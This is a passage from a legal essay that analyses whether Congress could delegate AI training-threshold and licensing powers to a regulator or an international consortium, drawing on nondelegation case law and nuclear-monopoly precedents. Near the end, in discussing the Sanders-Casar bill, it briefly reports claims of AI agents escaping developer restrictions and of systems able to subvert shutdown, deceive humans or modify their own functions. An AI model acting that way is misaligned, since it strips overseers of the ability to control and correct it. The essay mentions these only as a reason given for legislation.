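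Export law would also be a poor basis for giving the consortium a monopoly, because it restricts transfers to foreigners and doesn't reserve technology for an international body. If its member states set the consortium up abroad, it would be a foreign person under the regulations, and many of its researchers would be foreign nationals. An American laboratory could then need an export licence to give it controlled weights, but could train a new model at home without one.

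Even if such an order survived in court, it would be easy to reverse. Lutnick imposed the controls on Anthropic with one letter and removed them with another within 18 days. A new president could end the consortium's monopoly just as quickly, without findings like those in clause 5(b) or a vote in Congress. Other governments would be agreeing to give up their own frontier training in return for a promise that might not last beyond the next election.

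## How much guidance must Congress give the regulator?

A statute would give the consortium more security than any executive order, but the nondelegation doctrine requires the statute to guide how the regulator uses its power. The Supreme Court has rarely asked for much guidance. It has struck down only two statutes for giving too little, both in 1935, and in 2025 it declined to make the test stricter. Three justices dissented, and clause 2 of the example statute would probably fail the test they prefer.

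### A tariff on barium dioxide

In 1922 Congress set import duties and told the president to raise or lower, by up to half, any duty that failed to equalize production costs in the United States and the main competing country. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from four cents a pound to six. An importer objected that only Congress could set the rate.

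In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that an importer had challenged. Chief Justice Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress may let someone else set a duty if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for that person to follow. The law gave much more guidance than that phrase requires. The president had to investigate domestic and foreign production costs and set the duty to match the difference, within a fixed limit. Later courts have used Taft's phrase to uphold statutes that contain no calculation at all.

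### What was missing in 1935

Both failures came from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, an emergency response to the Depression. One part of the Act let the president ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", which was oil pumped in excess of the quotas that states such as Texas set to keep prices from collapsing. Anyone who broke the ban risked a fine or six months in jail.

In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of the National Industrial Recovery Act that let the president ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", which was oil produced in excess of state limits. Chief Justice Hughes found that the Act set no policy or standard for when to impose the ban and did not require the president to establish any fact first. The Act opened with a long list of aims, but they included both conserving natural resources and making the fullest use of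 productive capacity, so a president could have cited them for banning the shipments or for allowing them. Justice Cardozo, the only dissenter, thought the aims gave enough guidance for a power over one product and one kind of transaction.

Four months later, in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, Cardozo agreed with his colleagues. Another part of the Act let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, usually at the request of trade groups. The code for New York's live poultry trade set wages and hours and stopped customers from choosing individual chickens from a coop. A jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, of breaking the code.

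The Act never defined "fair competition". Before approving a code, the president had to find that the trade group was representative and that the code would not promote monopoly, but those findings barely limited what the code could contain. He could add or remove terms as he liked, for nearly any business in the country, a power Cardozo called "delegation running riot".

The hot oil law gave the president a narrow power with no instructions for using it, whereas the poultry case involved an enormous power with only a vague phrase as guidance. Clause 2 is closer to the hot oil law because it lets the regulator change just one number but doesn't give a reason for changing it or specify whether it should go up or down.

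### How little has been enough since

Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to grant broadcast licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commission relied on those words to refuse licences to stations whose contracts gave a network too much control over their programmes. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the rules and found the standard specific enough, given the field's complexity and the shortage of frequencies. *Gonzales v. Oregon* later showed that similar language may not support a surprising power that an agency claims under it, but the language can still be constitutional.

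The Clean Air Act presented a harder case. It tells EPA to set national air pollution standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Ozone has no known safe level, so an appeals court asked what principle EPA could use to choose any number above zero, and sent the standards back for EPA to supply one.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean no higher and no lower than necessary, and he held that Congress need not say exactly how much harm is too much. He also rejected the lower court's remedy of letting the agency adopt its own limits. If a statute gives away too much power, those limits can't cure it, because choosing them is itself a use of that power.

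Under that second holding, an AI regulator couldn't save clause 2 by publishing careful guidelines for updating the threshold, even ones that provide for public comment and tests by outside experts. The guidelines would help it defend any particular update as reasonable, though.

Scalia also wrote that the more power Congress gives an agency, the more guidance it must provide. An agency deciding which grain stores count as "country elevators" may need none. Standards that affect the entire economy require substantial guidance, though the clause he upheld provided it in a few words. The power to decide who may build the most capable AI models would be among those that require the most guidance.

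Nuclear power is the closest comparison in subject. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the licensing agency must refuse a reactor licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security or to the health and safety ...". In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), an objector to two planned reactors near Miami argued that the builder had to show they could withstand an enemy attack. The commission had excluded that issue by rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the commission, describing the Act as almost unique in how much it left to an agency.

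*Siegel* concerned what the Act required, and the court had no nondelegation challenge before it. Still, agencies have licensed reactors under these general words for seventy years. If Congress told an AI regulator to refuse any licence that would endanger national security or public safety, a challenger would have to explain why such general words are adequate for reactors but not for training runs.

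### The telephone fund

The Supreme Court most recently applied the test in full in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC calculates the share of their revenue they owe, which was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. The companies could pass the cost on to customers. The non-profit Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax.

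Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, looked in the statute for a general policy and for boundaries on the agency's authority, and found both. The statute requires the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" for the subsidies, which she read as a maximum as well as a minimum, much as Scalia had read "requisite". The statute also names the beneficiaries and restricts the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already used by most households. Without those restrictions, "sufficient" would mean little, because the FCC could subsidize anything it wanted.

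The Act describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC must redefine from time to time as technology advances. The challengers said this let the commission rewrite the programme. Kagan answered that the criteria stayed the same even when the services changed. The FCC might have subsidized a telephone line in 1996 and a broadband connection later, but it had to justify both by the same statutory criteria.

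Congress could use the same approach for an AI threshold. Clause 2 already allows the number to change, but it has no fixed criteria comparable to "essential, affordable and widely used."

Consumers' Research also wanted a special rule requiring Congress to set a rate or a numerical cap in laws that raise money. Kagan replied that the Court had already rejected such a rule in *Hampton* and again in 1989, and that the rule would endanger many ordinary statutes. The Federal Reserve, for example, charges its regional banks enough to cover its expenses. She added that a numerical cap is a poor test of how much power an agency has, because a law with tight verbal limits would fail it even though a law with a cap too high to matter would pass.

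Under her reasoning, Congress doesn't have to write a training threshold into the statute, whether 10^26 operations or any other number. If it does, the number alone may not be enough guidance. For example, a clause that barred the regulator from setting the threshold below 10^20 operations would be precise but still let the regulator cover most of the machine learning industry.

### Gorsuch's alternative

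Justice Gorsuch set out his stricter test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 statute required sex offenders to register and made it a crime not to. Congress left it to the Attorney General to "specify the applicability" of the requirement to the roughly half a million people convicted before the statute. Herman Gundy, one of them, faced punishment for failing to register.

Gorsuch would have struck down that provision. In his view, when a law governs what private people may do, Congress has to make the policy decisions itself. It can then let the executive fill in details or find the facts on which the rule depends. It can also give the executive broader discretion where the president already has constitutional powers, such as in foreign affairs. He wrote that Congress had been unable to agree on what the sex offender law should do about half a million people and had handed the problem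 to a prosecutor.

Kagan, writing for four justices, upheld the provision by reading it narrowly. She concluded from the statute's purpose and history that the Attorney General had to register all the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him discretion only over timing. She read the telephone statute similarly in 2025. Gorsuch complained that she had rewritten it by treating several criteria as binding when even the FCC had not. The Harvard Law Review's account of the case calls narrow interpretation Kagan's preferred way of avoiding nondelegation problems.

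Gorsuch's 2025 dissent focused on taxes. He argued that Congress had always set the rate when it let an agency impose a domestic tax, and that "universal service" was too vague to limit the tax in place of a rate. He treated fees differently because the cost of the service or the value of the benefit naturally limits them. Under his approach, a licensing agency that charged applicants for the cost of inspecting them would be fairly safe, but a levy on all AI companies to fund public safety research could need a rate set by Congress.

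In 2019 it looked as though a majority might adopt Justice Gorsuch's view. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined his *Gundy* dissent, and Justice Alito said he would reconsider the old test if enough colleagues were willing. Justice Kavanaugh, who had not taken part in the case, wrote a few months later that Gorsuch's analysis deserved attention. But in 2025 Roberts, Kavanaugh and Justice Barrett joined Justice Kagan's opinion, and only Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch. The 2026 tariff case did not change that count.

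Three votes are too few to strike down a statute, but a drafter should not ignore them. Kavanaugh and Roberts have changed position once already, and lower courts sometimes go further than the Supreme Court. In *Jarkesy v. SEC* (2022), the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had given the SEC no guidance on whether to bring fraud cases in court or before its own judges. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2024 on a different ground and didn't address that holding.

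### Applying both tests to the threshold

Clause 1 easily passes either test as applied to the excluded companies, because Congress itself excluded them. But it gives no criteria for granting or refusing the consortium's own application. A court would probably fill that gap from the rest of the statute, by holding that the regulator must grant the licence if the consortium meets the safety conditions. If Congress later admitted more applicants, the regulator would be choosing among them and would need at least a general standard like the one for reactors.

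Clause 2 is harder. The five clauses don't state a purpose, so a judge looking for Congress's general policy would have only the word "update" and whatever the treaty and the debates in Congress add. A judge who follows Kagan's method could reason that people update a figure when circumstances have made it obsolete. On that reading, the regulator may change the threshold only to keep covering the kind of model that 10^26 operations produced when Congress passed the law. This would probably save the clause, but the regulator could not lower the threshold merely because it had become more worried about smaller models.

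Gorsuch would be unlikely to accept so much repair to the statute. He would probably say that who may train a model is the statute's central policy question, and that a regulator who can change the answer without finding any particular fact is doing more than filling in details. The original figure of 10^26 helps the government a little because Congress chose it. After the first update, however, a company that broke the rule would be violating a limit the regulator chose.

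Congress could solve the problem by adding one sentence that requires the regulator to measure how much computation developers need to match a reference model trained with 10^26 operations. If better algorithms have cut that amount, the threshold would fall by the same factor. For example, if developers need only a fifth as much computation, the threshold would fall to 2 × 10^25. The regulator could reach 10^24 only by showing a hundredfold improvement. This is similar to the tariff in *Hampton*, where the president found a difference in costs and set the duty to match.

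The formula still leaves the regulator some discretion, because the value of *E* depends on which tests it uses. Algorithms may improve tenfold at writing software and twofold at biology, so the choice of tests can hide a policy choice. Congress could reduce that problem by naming the abilities that count. The formula would also leave the regulator powerless if a model below the line turned out to be dangerous for a reason unrelated to efficiency.

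A looser version would set the threshold at "the level requisite to prevent" listed harms, such as help with making biological weapons, and would require the regulator to explain its evidence. This gives the regulator more discretion and copies language the Court upheld in *Whitman*. Gorsuch might still object that Congress should decide how much risk to tolerate.

| Wording of the threshold | Majority's test | Gorsuch's test |
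|---|---|---|
| "Frontier training, as the regulator defines it" | Uncertain; depends on guidance elsewhere in the statute | Probably fails |
| 10^26, which the regulator may update (clause 2) | Probably passes, on a narrow reading | Probably fails |
| 10^26, adjusted to the level requisite to prevent listed harms | Passes | Uncertain |
| 10^26, adjusted by a formula for better algorithms | Passes | Probably passes |

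These are predictions, and they are in some tension with *Loper Bright*. Under that decision, an express power to define "frontier model" protects the regulator's definition in court, but the broader that power is, the more guidance the Constitution requires Congress to give. Congress can meet both needs by giving the regulator the power to define the term and stating what the definition must achieve.

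### What recent drafts would tell the regulator

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the Sanders-Casar bill sets its own starting threshold, defining advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The bill would pause work on such systems until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell one.

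The initial pause delegates very little, because Congress would choose the threshold and impose the ban. Ending it involves more delegation, because the timing depends on when the department finishes hiring and writing rules, and a president who liked the pause could take years over both. A deadline, or a list of the subjects the rules must cover, would leave the department less discretion.

The sponsors' stated goal for charters is safe and secure development, which is about as specific as the standard for reactors. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. It also says the bill would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics," including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's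 own functions.

That list could also guide changes to the threshold. If the department can change it, as Wilkins's description of the bill suggests, a general aim of safety would probably be enough guidance for the majority in *Consumers' Research*. Congress would have a much better answer to Gorsuch if it let the department lower the threshold only when testing showed that models below it had the listed abilities.

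A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, delegated less. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models with certain general or dangerous uses, and required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. An agency that only recommends a number exercises no lawmaking power, but Congress must then find time to act on the recommendation.

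The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has drafted model bills for Congress. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) included permits for AI development, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) kept these elements and based permits on audits by independent private firms.

A permit statute has to say what an applicant must prove, so Congress can conveniently put its guidance there. Suppose the statute told the regulator to score each application on the developer's security against theft, its tests for dangerous abilities and its plan for shutting a model down. The regulator would still decide how many points a security plan deserved, but it could not refuse a permit because it disliked the company's politics or wanted fewer competitors. Courts could check its reasons against the list. Congress would satisfy Gorsuch more fully if it also set the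 passing score, since a regulator free to choose the score could reject nearly every applicant or none. Private auditors would raise a separate question if their verdict bound the regulator.

Congress would need to give separate guidance for emergency powers. A statute that let the regulator halt any training run "in an emergency" would grant the sort of discretion that troubled Hughes in the hot oil case, unless it defined an emergency and limited how long a halt could last.

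### When breaking the rule is a crime

Since 1812 the Supreme Court has held that federal judges can't create crimes, because defining them is Congress's job. If training without a license is a crime, an agency that changes the licensing threshold comes close to creating one. Someone could go to prison for a training run that would have been legal the day before, although Congress had not voted on the new threshold.

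The Court has nevertheless allowed agencies to write rules that carry criminal penalties, if Congress makes it a crime to break them. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), it let prosecutors charge ranchers who had grazed sheep in a forest reserve without the permit the Agriculture Secretary required. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), it upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had exceeded the maximum wartime prices an official had set under the "fair and equitable" standard.

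The Attorney General can temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a drug banned this way argued that Congress must give more guidance when violators can be sent to prison. Justice O'Connor acknowledged that the precedents were unclear, but she didn't decide the question because the statute would have passed a stricter test anyway. It required the Attorney General to consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice. It also limited how long the ban could last.

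*Touby* is a useful model for a threshold that the regulator may need to lower quickly. Congress could let the regulator lower it for one year in an emergency, after giving notice and considering evidence listed in the statute, and require a slower process to make the change permanent. Congress could also reserve prison for people who exceed the threshold set in the statute, and punish those who exceed only a lower, updated threshold with civil fines. A company would then have less to gain from a nondelegation challenge, and Gorsuch and Thomas would have less reason to support one.

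By contrast, the Sanders-Casar bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

The bill's definition of superintelligence also raises a problem of breadth, which delegation cases don't address. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

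The objection has some merit. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, justified the bill by citing AI agents that had already escaped their developers' restrictions, and said the ban would cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to make clear what it forbids. If Congress let the department clarify the definition, companies would get clearer notice, but the department would then be deciding what the crime is. A computing threshold avoids the vagueness problem, whether Congress or the department sets it, because a developer can calculate how much computing a training run will use before starting it.

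### If the president can't dismiss the regulator

Congress has made some agencies independent by letting the president remove their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Supporters of the consortium might want that protection for an AI regulator, so that a new president couldn't replace its leaders and undermine the treaty.

In his *Consumers' Research* concurrence, Justice Kavanaugh accepts broad delegations to the president, who answers to voters, but objects to giving the same discretion to officials whom neither the voters nor the president can remove. His proposed remedies are to let the president dismiss those officials or to apply a stricter intelligible-principle test to independent agencies, which might include sending their proposed rules to Congress for approval. He didn't have to choose in this case because no statute restricts the president's power to remove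 FCC commissioners.

The protection rests on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which let Congress shield members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. The Court took up the future of that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a commissioner whom President Trump had fired. The Harvard Law Review had already judged that the precedent probably would not last. To the extent that presidents can dismiss such officials at will, the regulator loses its independence, and Kavanaugh's reason for demanding more guidance no longer applies.

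Congress can avoid the dispute by putting the licensing power in an ordinary executive department, as the Sanders-Casar bill does with its cabinet-level agency. That would also help with the foreign-affairs argument. If Congress instead chose an independent commission and presidents still could not remove its members freely, Kavanaugh might join Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito in holding that a bare power to update the threshold was too broad. The challengers would then need only one more vote, most likely from Roberts or Barrett.

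## May Congress make one international body the only eligible licensee?

Clause 3 reserves every frontier training licence for the consortium. Taken alone, it is the easiest part of the example statute to defend against a nondelegation challenge, because Congress chooses the licensee and gives nobody else power over that choice. The clause would probably satisfy even Justice Gorsuch's stricter test.

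The major questions doctrine adds little difficulty, because the word "only" leaves judges almost nothing to interpret.

This argument assumes that Congress knows which body it has chosen. It is weaker if the body doesn't exist yet, if the president picks it, or if its members rewrite its charter after the statute passes.

### The nuclear monopoly

Congress has reserved a dangerous technology for a single body before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the "exclusive owner" of all plants for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and barred anyone else from making the material. The Act also gave the Commission ownership of any fissionable material already in private hands and promised to compensate the former owners.

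The Act exempted research facilities that, in the Commission's opinion, could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress itself therefore chose the monopolist and left the monopoly's limits to an agency's technical judgment, much as clauses 3 and 2 do.

In 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to bring in private industry. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let the Commission license companies to own and run reactors, and required it to issue commercial licences "on a nonexclusive basis". Eisenhower also wanted private ownership of fissionable material, but Congress refused to permit it, according to the Eisenhower Foundation, which holds a budget official's letter to him about the bill. That part of the monopoly lasted until Congress ended it by statute in 1964. President Johnson said in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear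 Materials* (1964) that government ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry.

The 1954 Act also barred the Commission from licensing any company that it had reason to believe foreigners owned, controlled or dominated. This rule helped to end a plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The American partner pulled out, which left the French company EDF as the only applicant (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Congress relaxed the bar for reactors in 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now issues the licences, then changed its regulations to match and confirmed that the new rule would take effect in July (NRC, 2026).

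At each of these stages, Congress decided who was eligible and the agency applied that decision. This is good evidence that Congress may set eligibility for a dangerous technology by statute, even if only one body qualifies.

The nuclear comparison offers weaker support for choosing an international body, because the nuclear monopoly belonged to the U.S. government. The president appointed the Commission's five members with the Senate's consent, could remove them for neglect of duty, and had to approve weapons production each year. If the Commission ran a plant badly, Americans could hold their own government responsible. The consortium would answer to several governments, and the United States might have only one vote among many.

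The nuclear laws would have excluded a body like the consortium. The 1946 Act prohibited licences for foreign governments, and the 1954 bar on foreign control would probably have kept out an organisation run mostly by foreign states. Congress has used its power over eligibility to keep foreigners out of a sensitive industry, whereas clause 3 would use it to put an international body in charge of one. The satellite monopoly that Congress set up in 1962 is closer to clause 3 in one respect, since it favoured a private company.

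There was also much less private business to displace in 1946. The Act transferred the plants and materials of the wartime bomb programme from one part of the government to another. Clause 3, by contrast, would close an existing line of work to companies that have spent billions of dollars on it. This matters more to whether the companies are owed compensation than to whether the delegation is valid, but it would make judges examine the statute more closely.

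These statutes are not court rulings either, and the court in *Siegel*, the 1968 reactor case, did not review the 1954 Act under the nondelegation doctrine.

### Three ways to name the licensee

Congress would be safest naming a body that already exists, such as "the organization established by the treaty signed at Geneva on March 1, 2028". The regulator would then only have to check that the applicant is that organization.

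Even this wording leaves a gap, because the consortium will need contractors. If its licence covers anyone it hires, it could hire one American laboratory to run its training and exclude the others. The consortium would then decide which American companies may do frontier work, although Congress appeared to have settled the matter. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave some coal producers power over their competitors, so the gap is worth closing. The 1946 Act offers a model. It let companies produce fissionable material under contract, but only in the Commission's own plants and under frequent inspection, and they could not subcontract without permission. An AI statute could similarly require the regulator to approve each contractor against listed standards.

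Congress might instead legislate before the treaty is finished, and reserve licences for "the organization established by a treaty on the joint development of frontier AI". Congress would then have chosen the type of body, but negotiators would decide who belongs to it, how its members vote and where it operates. The Senate would still have to consent to the treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the House would have no further say.

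The 1946 Act offers some precedent for writing a statute around an agreement that doesn't exist yet. Any provision of the Act that conflicted with a later treaty, or with a later international agreement that Congress had approved, would lose its force. The Commission also had to give "maximum effect" to the policies in such an agreement. Congress kept both rules in 1954. But no international body ever took over the American monopoly, so the rules never had to support anything as large as clause 3. They also conceded less than they appear to, because a later treaty that takes effect without further legislation can override an earlier statute anyway.

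The case for leniency in *Major Questions About International Agreements* is stronger for a future organisation than for a named body, because Congress would be legislating while other governments were still negotiating. A court would probably uphold the clause if Congress described the organisation in enough detail, for example by requiring American membership, a minimum number of other members and a ban on any single state controlling the votes.

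Without that detail, the main risk is that negotiators create a different kind of body from the one Congress described. Suppose they fail to agree on joint development and instead create an inspectorate that checks national laboratories. The inspectorate is an international AI body, but it doesn't train models. The president might argue that it can hold the licence and pass the work to laboratories it has inspected. A judge looking for the best reading of the statute would probably disagree, because Congress had described an organisation for joint development.

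Timing is also a problem. If clause 1 took effect at once, nobody could legally train a frontier model until the treaty entered into force. Congress may want that, as Hausenloy and colleagues did, but a president who disliked the treaty could prolong the complete ban by refusing to negotiate. Congress could avoid this by having clause 1 take effect on the same day as the treaty, or by setting an end date for the complete ban.

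The loosest wording would reserve licences for "an international organization the President certifies". The President would then choose the body and when to certify it, and could perhaps replace it later. Read literally, the clause would let him certify an organization with no connection to AI, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee. More realistically, he could certify a new partnership between the United States and one ally, with a favoured American company doing the work.

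Government lawyers would point out that presidents already designate international organisations under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. However, the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* limits that power to organisations that the United States has joined under a treaty or an Act of Congress. Designation also mainly gives an organisation legal protections and tax exemptions, and doesn't determine who may operate in an American industry.

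The 1935 hot oil case is a better guide to how a challenger would argue, because the certification clause sets no standard for choosing the organisation, just as that law set none for when to ban shipments. A majority that followed Justice Kagan's method might find some guidance elsewhere in the statute, such as in Clause 4, which is written for an organisation whose council can set safety conditions. Justice Kavanaugh might accept the certification clause because the president answers to voters and the subject involves other governments. Justice Gorsuch would probably reply that the president's own diplomatic powers don't extend to choosing who may run a computation in Texas.

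| Wording of clause 3 | What Congress leaves open | Majority's test | Gorsuch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named, existing body | Who works for it | Passes | Passes |
| The body that a future treaty creates | Its members, voting rules and starting date | Probably passes | Uncertain; better with a list of required features |
| An international organization the President certifies | Which body, when, and for how long | Uncertain | Probably fails |

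These are predictions. Congress could strengthen the option in the last row without naming a body. It could limit certification to an organisation that the United States has joined by treaty, require the president to find that the organisation meets listed security standards, and allow only one certification at a time. It should also specify when the president may withdraw a certification. The 1945 Act lets a president revoke an organisation's designation for abuse "or for any other reason". If the licensing statute copied those words, a president could end the consortium's monopoly almost as easily as revoking an executive order.

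### When the consortium changes

An organisation's membership and rules can change while its name stays the same. For example, the consortium might have twelve members when Congress passes the statute. By the time it applies to renew its licence five years later, three allies might have left, a rival power might have joined, and a charter amendment might have given every member a veto.

In clause 3, "the consortium" could mean the organisation in whatever form it later takes, or only the organisation as it existed when Congress approved it. The first reading makes the constitutional problem worse, because foreign governments could change who holds an American monopoly by amending the consortium's charter, without a vote in Congress.

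In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court majority relied on an old rule about statutes that refer to other law. A reference to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it changes, while a reference to a particular statute by title normally adopts the text as it stood when the referring statute was enacted. If a court extended the rule to charters, a clause that cited the consortium's founding treaty by title and date might tie eligibility to the original terms. But the rule concerns bodies of law, not organisations, and Justice Breyer argued in dissent that purpose and history settle such questions better than any general rule. The clause should therefore specify whether eligibility depends on the treaty's original terms or follows later amendments.

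Presidents have treated successor organisations inconsistently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, still has its immunities in the United States under a 1950 order that designated its European predecessor. When the African Union replaced the Organization of African Unity, the president revoked the old order and issued a new one.

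Congress took more care when it relaxed the bar on foreign-controlled reactors. As the NRC explained in the Federal Register (2026), the exemption covers the governments, companies and citizens of India and of countries that belonged to the OECD on July 9, 2024, the day the statute became law. Countries that join the OECD later are not exempt. Turkey was a member but was excluded because one of its defence agencies was under certain American sanctions on that date. The final list has 37 countries, and the NRC had no discretion to add others.

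Congress paired this fixed list with a test that can change. The NRC must still apply the general security and safety standard for reactors before it licenses an exempt applicant, and it checks current sanctions lists as part of that review.

The same combination would suit clause 3. Congress could make the consortium eligible only while the United States remains a member, countries on a list in the statute hold most of the votes, and no single government controls the council. The regulator would have to verify these facts before each renewal and make a separate finding about security. Congress could also borrow from its law on UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. That law bars American officials from approving a charter amendment that creates new obligations for the United States unless Congress authorizes the approval.

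Because the required features are fixed, one member's departure could force all frontier training in the United States to stop. If the departure left the listed countries without a majority, the only eligible licensee would lose its eligibility. A one-year grace period would give the members time to restore the majority or Congress time to amend the statute.

### Supervising a licensee that may be immune

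Suppose the regulator suspects that the consortium has broken a safety condition at a data centre in Virginia. If the consortium were an ordinary company, the regulator could send inspectors, fine it and ask a court to enforce the fine. But if the president had designated the consortium under the 1945 Act, it could turn the inspectors away and ask the court to dismiss the case. The Act gives a designated organisation the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government. Officials also can't search its property unless it expressly waives that protection, and its archives are "inviolable".

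*Jam* reduced the first of these protections. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank group, had lent $450 million for a coal power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued the corporation in Washington over pollution from the plant. The corporation claimed the almost complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Court held, by seven votes to one, that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which doesn't cover certain commercial activity connected to the United States.

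Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by asking whether private parties carry out activities of that type. An AI regulator could argue that training models and selling access to them is commercial because private companies do both. The consortium might answer that clause 3 bars all private parties from frontier training. The regulator has the better argument, since a legal monopoly doesn't change the type of activity, but its argument would be weaker if the consortium trained models only for its member governments and sold nothing.

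Chief Justice Roberts also noted in *Jam* that an organisation's charter can set a different level of immunity. The charter of the International Monetary Fund, for example, protects it from every form of judicial process unless it waives that protection. He added that the rule on lawsuits changes with the law on foreign governments, while the rule on searches is fixed. *Jam* therefore does not help the regulator enter the data centre.

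Making a waiver of immunity a condition of the licence may solve only part of the problem. The 1945 Act allows an organisation to waive its immunity from lawsuits for a particular proceeding or "by the terms of any contract", and to expressly waive its immunity from searches. A licence may not count as a contract, so the regulator should also get a signed agreement that lasts as long as the licence. But the Act mentions no waiver for its protection of archives or its ban on confiscating an organisation's property. The consortium could therefore claim that its training logs are archives, or that the regulator may inspect a dangerous model but not seize it.

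Congress can deal with those gaps in the statute by providing that the 1945 Act doesn't apply to the enforcement of a training licence. The treaty would need a matching provision, or the United States could break its promises to the other members whenever the regulator enforced a licence. The president can also limit an organisation's immunities by executive order, as presidents have done for the police organisation INTERPOL, but this is less reliable because a later president could reverse the order.

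A waiver would solve most of the legal problem, but the regulator might still hesitate to punish the consortium. It could impose its strongest sanction, revoking the licence or letting it expire, without suing the consortium. Any commercial cloud provider working for the consortium would have no immunity and would have to stop. However, the regulator would have no other licensee, and other governments would object, so it might tolerate violations for which it would shut down an ordinary company. If a federal agency could not realistically punish the consortium, lawyers defending the statute would also find it harder to show that the agency controls it.

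### Objections outside the delegation doctrines

Excluded companies would still have other constitutional objections even if a court agreed that Congress delegated nothing in clause 3. On free speech, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights, and they think courts would permit a well-designed approval system. But they analyse systems in which companies can apply, so their conclusion gives less support to a monopoly. Companies could also claim that the ban takes their property without compensation, or that it denies them equal protection by excluding a laboratory as safe as the consortium. Or they could call clause 3 a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial, although the clause names only the body it favours.

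## May the international body make decisions that bind people in the United States?

Clause 3 gives the consortium a licence, which only lets it do something that would otherwise be illegal. Clause 4 gives the consortium's council power over other people. If the council lowers the threshold, a company in Seattle with no connection to the consortium must stop training runs that were legal the week before.

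The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether Congress can let an international body make decisions that bind people in the United States. Its closest cases concern private businesses, and they suggest that clause 4 is the part of the example statute most likely to fail.

### Coal producers and their rivals

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers set working hours for their whole industry. If companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every other producer had to follow those limits. A similar rule covered minimum wages in each district.

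The Supreme Court struck down these provisions in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling them delegation "in its most obnoxious form". Courts presume that officials are disinterested, but these producers' business interests often conflicted with those of the smaller firms they regulated. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court found that the provisions violated the smaller producers' Fifth Amendment right to due process.

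In 1937 Congress tried again, this time letting boards of coal producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's authority and supervision. The industry may still have had a lot of influence, but no price took effect unless the commission adopted it.

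Clause 4 resembles the 1935 law. A lower threshold would leave the consortium with fewer rivals and make its models more valuable. In one respect the conflict of interest is worse than in *Carter Coal*, because the large producers had to obey the hours they set, whereas the consortium has a licence to exceed the council's threshold.

Supporters could reply that governments would sit on the council and would lower the threshold only for safety reasons. That may be true, but the Court in *Carter Coal* objected to the producers' position without requiring proof that they had abused it.

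### The telephone fund's administrator

*Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case on telephone subsidies, also tested the private nondelegation doctrine. A private non-profit company runs the subsidy fund day to day. Every quarter it adds up the telephone companies' revenue forecasts and estimates what the subsidies will cost, and the FCC uses those figures to calculate what each company owes. The challengers argued that the FCC had let a private company set the charge.

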